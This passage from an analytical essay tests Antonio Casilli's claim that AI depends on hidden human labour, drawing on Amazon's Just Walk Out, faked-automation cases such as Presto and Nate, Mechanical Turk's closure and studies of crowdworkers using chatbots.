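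Amazon called the 70 percent figure inaccurate and said that the share of sales needing review had fallen since 2022. When Del Rey asked Kumar about the 700 figure, he did not deny it outright. He said it sounded high, but that he did not know the number. He said that in the early days of the large stores his team had labelled "a significant portion" of transactions to train the algorithms, but had done so afterwards, when no receipt depended on the labels. He said that reviews used to produce a receipt were a very small percentage, but refused to give the figure.

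### How the story changed in April 2024

Gizmodo repeated the figures when Amazon announced the removal. Pixel Envy's *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* quotes Gizmodo's wording: "The cashiers were simply moved off-site, and they watched you as you shopped." Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) reports that a snippet of the Gizmodo story went viral.

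Wayt was unhappy with the attention. In a column that April for The Information, he called the episode a telling example of how online media spread and distort information. He restated his original report that the workers in India labelled footage for training and double-checked some transactions. He did not describe them watching shoppers live or ringing up their groceries. Amazon had disputed the size of the workforce but conceded that its staff did both the labelling and the checking. Wayt also noted that the same facts had attracted little notice in May 2023, when people were still amazed by chatbots. Del Rey had a similar experience with his report that people were working behind the scenes before the first Go store opened to the public.

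In its formal reply on 17 April, Amazon (2024) called it untrue that the system "relies on human reviewers watching from afar". It said that its staff label shopping data but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", and that the software produces the receipts automatically. This denial rules out live video, but a person could still check a recording before the receipt goes out. Kumar confirmed that this sometimes happened in an interview that Fortune published the same day.

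Kumar said Amazon removed the system because people on a big weekly shop want to see a running total and know whether their coupons have worked, which Just Walk Out could not show them. Amazon did not give human checking as the reason. Amazon replaced the system with the Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen on which customers scan their own purchases. Kumar agreed that the carts would always be cheaper.

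An Amazon spokesman said the company was changing the layout and products of its Fresh stores, and that each change would have meant significant retraining for Just Walk Out but much less for the carts. This supports the premise of Casilli's theory of structural dependence that AI keeps needing fresh data as conditions change, but it also shows that a company can respond by choosing a technology that needs less of it. Part of the work then shifted to shoppers, who do it unpaid, which Ekbia and Nardi would recognise as heteromation.

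### Preparation, verification or impersonation?

The work of Presto's agents is easy to classify as impersonation because the original system would have taken no orders without them, even though software handled the speech at both ends. In the newer version, about 30 percent of orders would have gone through without an agent, and most of the rest relied on impersonation.

At Amazon, labelling old footage is preparation, because it doesn't affect that day's bills. Auditing sampled sessions is verification, and so is checking uncertain purchases before a receipt goes out. But these checks come close to impersonation when the software has no usable answer and a person decides who took an item.

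It is unclear whether most of the 700 reviews took place before or after customers got their receipts. If most came before, people helped produce a large share of the bills at Amazon's stores in 2022, and an article that spoke of magic without mentioning them was seriously misleading. If most came afterwards, as Kumar says, they were an expensive way of training a new system. The Information's source said the system "required" the reviews, which somewhat supports the first reading. Kumar had an obvious interest in saying they came afterwards, but his account is consistent with Amazon's recent move into much larger stores. Amazon could settle the question by publishing the share of receipts that people checked before they were sent. The current evidence of faked automation is far weaker for Amazon than for Presto.

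Many critics have used Just Walk Out to make the same argument as Casilli, but he does not seem to have commented on it publicly. The nearest thing is a conversation about cashierless stores with Lorenzo Tecleme on Unchained, a podcast of the Italian site Valori.it. Casilli (2025) announced the conversation on his blog that October, in *Two Conversations on Sustainability and Finance (and AI) with Valori.it*. He called such stores "another facet of automation" there, but did not mention Amazon or give his opinion of the stores. Gizmodo, not Casilli, wrote that the cashiers had moved off-site.

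### Just Walk Out in 2026

Amazon had as many as 28 of its own Go stores in early 2023 and then began closing them, according to Wayt's *Amazon Learns Tech Isn't Everything in Retail Stores*. In January 2026 it announced that it would close the rest, along with every Fresh store. Newser's *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores* (2026) reported 57 Fresh and 15 Go stores at that point, while Fortune (2026) reported 14 Go stores. Most closed on 1 February, but those in California stayed open longer to meet state rules, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon's store closures may signal for unattended retail*.

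The technology is doing better than the shops. Other businesses had it in more than 85 locations in September 2023 and more than 140 in April 2024. Amazon says the number had passed 360, in five countries, by January 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that more than 40 of Amazon's North American warehouses also use it in their break rooms. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) describes a new installation that September. Most of these are small shops where people buy one or two things in a hurry, and the cameras can track those purchases more easily than a family's weekly groceries. They probably need fewer human reviews than the Fresh stores did in 2022, but these figures don't show how many.

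## The claim under test, 2025 and 2026

*En attendant les robots* came out three years before ChatGPT, and the software it described mostly sorted pictures, transcribed speech or recommended products. For the English edition, *Waiting for Robots*, Casilli had to extend his argument to programs that write fluent text on almost any subject.

### What the English edition adds

Lamoureux (2025) describes the book's new material in *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots*, a review for a French journal of labour sociology. In a reworked introduction, Casilli compares AI to a used car because it needs a lot of maintenance, and says that people in poorer countries do most of this work. He also discusses Twitter, which cut its staff from 7,500 to 1,000 after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and left users to check information themselves.

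Casilli argues that generative AI still needs people to train it, verify it and sometimes imitate it. The example of imitation that Lamoureux mentions is weak support because it doesn't involve generative AI. It concerns people who spot shoplifters on security cameras, a job that AI supposedly does. Casilli was more tentative in an interview with the German journal Soziopolis (Casilli and Kill, 2024, *Je weiter der Ausbau der künstlichen Intelligenz voranschreitet*), where he said that ChatGPT depended on trainers, verifiers and, "who knows", perhaps imitators.

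The interview's headline, which Casilli translates on his blog as *The More AI Progresses, the Greater the Need for Human Labor* (2024), is a stronger claim than his thesis of structural dependence, because AI could always need some human labour and still need less of it every year. To support the headline, he cites OpenAI's recruitment of workers in Kenya, the Philippines, India, Turkey and elsewhere. So a very capable product needed many people, but he does not compare it with earlier products to show that the need had grown.

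Asked how common imitation was, Casilli gave no rate but said it was "not so rare" and that companies dislike talking about it. His main example was again Google Duplex, the restaurant-booking assistant, but he now said that people had made or assisted about 40 percent of its calls. The 25 percent figure in his 2020 paper covered only calls that people placed.

In 2025 he told the WageIndicator Foundation's podcast that data work "will remain necessary as long as we continue to develop AI", according to Arets in *The myth of automation*. He gave much the same reasons as in the 2020 paper. He put the number of data workers at about 150 million, citing estimates from the World Bank or Oxford. Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* gives his more recent estimate as over 160 million. These figures are probably far too high for the workforce behind AI. The World Bank's 2023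 estimate, whose low end was 154 million, covered all kinds of online gig workers, including freelance designers and programmers.

### The Stanford study of young workers

In August 2025, three Stanford researchers used a large payroll database to report that generative AI had significantly reduced employment among Americans aged 22 to 25. They found the drop in work that AI automates, not in work where it assists people. Casilli replied in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* (2025) that these workers had not lost their jobs to AI. He thinks companies have turned them into contractors, so they no longer appear on the payroll.

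Much of his post is about the lead author, Erik Brynjolfsson, who runs a business that sells companies the same kind of task analysis. This is a reason to read the study carefully, but it doesn't make the payroll figures wrong. Casilli's methodological objection is better. The study partly relies on records of what people ask the chatbot Claude to do, and someone who asks it to translate a letter may not be a translator.

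In his own explanation, Casilli identifies a real gap in the payroll database, which cannot show freelance work, but he offers no figures on freelancers. He also describes a shift that has lasted more than a decade, which does not explain why the drop was concentrated among the youngest workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. At the end of the post he quotes a German professor, Christian Gärtner, who notes that hiring was already falling in late 2022, too early for generative AI to be the cause. That timing fits poorly with the Stanford researchers' account, and also with a trend dating from the early 2010s.

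Il Post's *Un caso lampante di AI che hanno sostituito il lavoro umano* (2026) cites 2024 research that found a marked fall in advertisements for freelance writing, because companies were using AI directly. The remaining jobs were more complex and better paid. Some young writers may have moved from staff jobs to freelance platforms, as Casilli suggests, but they would have found less of their old work there.

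### Nate and Builder.ai

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping site after a single tap. Prosecutors alleged that its true automation rate was effectively zero, and that contractors in a Philippine call centre filled in the orders by hand while Saniger raised more than $40 million. If the allegations are true, Nate is an even clearer case of faked automation than Presto, whose software at least transcribed what drivers said. But Nate ran out of money in January 2023, so the case is evidence about an earlier generation of start-ups.

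Builder.ai is a more famous example but a much weaker one. The London company, backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps and advertised an AI assistant called Natasha. After it became insolvent in May 2025, a story spread online that 700 engineers in India had been posing as its AI. Former engineers denied this to Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. They said the company employed developers to build customers' apps, as a software agency would, and that Natasha was a separate piece of working software.

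The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of the app-building its AI did. That is a credible complaint about advertising, but it doesn't follow that anyone typed Natasha's replies by hand.

Casilli does not seem to have commented on Nate or Builder.ai. In March 2026, the ten latest posts on his blog, going back to mid-2025, included pieces on Uber, Meta and Scale AI, but none had either company's name in its title.

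### Why Mechanical Turk closed

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and said it would add no more features, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). News emerged on 25 August that the whole marketplace would shut on 30 September, giving workers and requesters about five weeks to find alternatives.

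Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) explain how people will get their money. The closure also means that customers of SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's data-labelling service, and Amazon Augmented AI, its human-review service, can no longer send work to Mechanical Turk's workers. Amazon had used the marketplace to supply both AI preparation and AI verification.

Amazon said it had decided to close the service "following an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that the company gave no further reason. Other explanations are interpretations. Il Post's headline calls the platform's decline a glaring case of AI replacing human work, and the article reports that some observers had read the July restrictions that way. Krista Pawloski, a worker who organises with the advocacy group Turkopticon, blamed years of neglect, saying that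 Amazon had put fewer resources into the site while rivals appeared and that many workers had moved to those rivals.

The two explanations are compatible, because Amazon might have invested more if it had expected demand to last. But Pawloski also said that some insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk and were scrambling for a replacement. Software had evidently not taken over all the work when Amazon closed the site.

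### Workers who used chatbots

By then, many of the people on Mechanical Turk had begun using AI to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers there a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a detector on human-written summaries from an earlier study and on summaries written by ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It classified 21 of them (46 percent) as probably written by AI, or 15 (33 percent) with a much stricter threshold.

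The detector was good at this task, and it classified as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers had deliberately picked a job that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The Next Web was therefore wrong to conclude from the result that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk's workers used AI for their tasks.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, using Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics. Their most useful comparison is between 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific who took the same five-minute survey for $1.25. The survey page logged keystrokes, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in one from elsewhere, pasted at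 least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

The answers support the method. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users across the study chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 respondents. Most people who had apparently answered for themselves described a red ball as "round" or a "circle", while the suspected chatbot users usually used "sphere" or "spherical".

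Still, Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. If a few people were running many accounts, the share of dishonest accounts would be much higher than the share of dishonest workers. The survey can't be compared directly with the 2023 experiment, because the task and the detection method were different, though Il Post makes that comparison when it says the proportion rose to 80 percent.

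Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk did not solve the problem. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5 percent of a second group there may still have used AI, and 29.4 percent gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. On Prolific, by contrast, they detected no AI use after simply asking workers not to use it. Workers on both sites had equal access to chatbots, so chatbots cannot be the whole reason Mechanical Turk's data was so poor. This supports Pawloski's view that the platform had problems of its own.

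### Is the era of humans posing as machines over?

The Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor wrote on 14 July 2026 that "the era of humans pretending to be machines is over", and that machines were now pretending to be humans. Her column, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), came out after Amazon had announced the July restrictions but before it announced the closure. Language models can do many of the simple jobs that companies once gave to a crowd. One worker she quotes wrote on Reddit, "Training those AIs looks like we digged our own grave."

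Xu and Malkin's survey supports the second half of her verdict well. Researchers paid for human opinions and often seem to have received a chatbot's, which is the reverse of faked automation. The first half doesn't follow from the decline of Mechanical Turk, because requesters there knew they were hiring people. The workers behind Presto and Nate were abroad and employed through other channels, and those companies could have misled investors just as easily if Mechanical Turk had never existed.

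The column counts against Casilli's claim that progress raises the need for human labour. People on Mechanical Turk labelled data, software learned to do more of the labelling, and at least some of those workers were no longer needed. Casilli can answer that the total amount of human work has grown because new kinds have replaced the old. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that automation structurally depends on human labour, but it does little for workers whose kind of work has gone.

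Krystal Kauffman writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that she joined the site in 2015, after an illness meant she had to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job. She became an organiser with Turkopticon in 2020. Workers' complaints included faulty algorithms that suspended their accounts, requesters who rejected finished work in bulk, and a security system that could ban relatives who shared an internet connection. She says only a fraction of workers saw the closure banner, and most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon's email came two days later.

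Kauffman insists that the workers' labour "is still needed". This is well supported as a general statement about AI, but her article has no figures on whether other platforms want the same people for the same tasks. Her stronger argument is that Amazon has a responsibility to these workers, because it built a business on people who had few alternatives and then gave them a month's notice. That complaint would be fair even if AI could now do every task on the site.

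Casilli does not seem to have published a response to the closure. He spoke to Democracy Now! in the week it became public and called data workers "the secret ingredient of AI itself", but the programme's introduction to the interview does not mention Mechanical Turk.

### Do people still train AI?

People still train AI, and some of them now earn far more than Mechanical Turk paid. O'Connor found Mercor, a company that recruits people for this work, offering journalists and finance specialists $80 to $120 an hour. Julián Posada, whose 2026 book *Platform Extractivism* follows data workers in Venezuela, warns that better-qualified people may not escape the insecurity of the older work. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises his argument that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

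Casilli thinks the experts get too much attention. In an undated interview, *Behind every algorithm*, he says that companies have recruited a few specialists since ChatGPT and show them off to impress investors, but that these specialists are very much in the minority. Most data workers, he says, still do fragmented work for low pay, although many are overqualified for it. His team has met such workers in Madagascar, Kenya and Brazil, so he is right that they exist. But a team that looks for badly paid workers will find them whether or not their share of the workforce is shrinking. A count of hours or wages across the industry would settle whether it is, but neither Casilli nor O'Connor provides one.

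Companies are also paying for recordings of physical work. In *Employés… à se remplacer*, Guillaud (2026) describes Dre Wooden, a hairdresser near Dallas who wears a vest with five cameras while he cuts customers' hair. A company pays him for the recordings, which other people annotate so that robots can learn from them. One platform, Shift, reportedly pays more than 35,000 people in about fifteen countries for this kind of work.

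Wooden is fairly happy with the arrangement. Virginia Gutierrez, a nail technician who also records her work, says the pay is above the minimum wage but far below what the data is worth, and that companies no longer need the person once they have captured a trade's know-how. If she is right, recording any one trade is temporary work, even if AI companies always have another trade to record. Making these recordings is AI preparation of the sort Casilli describes, but it is also part of an attempt to replace the people who make them, and he tends to dismiss such replacement as a myth.

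### Do people still check it?

The finance specialists Mercor recruits check documents, spreadsheets and slides for errors, and grade AI output. Some of this work probably feeds back into training, so, as with the transcriber J., the line between preparation and verification is unclear. Instawork, the company that supplies Wooden's equipment, says robots will still need human supervision and maintenance. This is a prediction, and the company has an interest in reassuring the people it films.

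The evidence shows that people still check AI systems' answers, but not how much checking they do per answer, which matters more for Casilli's claim that the need for human work is rising. Amazon's old target for reviews of Just Walk Out sales would have kept people in the system while removing most of their work per sale. The total number of reviews could still have grown if sales had grown faster than the review rate fell.

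### Do people still stand in for it unseen?

Waymo's driverless taxis are a useful case because people help them from a distance. In February 2026 the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of these helpers work in the Philippines. He said they give a car guidance in confusing situations but do not drive it remotely.

If that is accurate, the helpers' work falls between verification and impersonation. A car that has stopped at a blocked road may need a person's judgement to go on, but software does the driving before and after. Without the helpers, some cars would get stuck, whereas every Presto restaurant with the original system would have stopped taking orders. Passengers can't see the helpers and may not know they exist, but Waymo has described this assistance publicly. The assistance is evidence that a very advanced automatic service still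 uses people in low-wage countries, but it does little to show that the service is fake.

None of the cases here involves a company secretly using people in place of its AI in 2026. This gives some support to O'Connor, especially since language models have made it cheaper to build a product that works. But successful deception takes time to come to light. Presto installed its first agent-dependent system in 2022 and the SEC issued its order in 2025, while prosecutors charged Nate's founder more than two years after the company ran out of money. A start-up faking its automation today could easily stay out of the public record until 2028.
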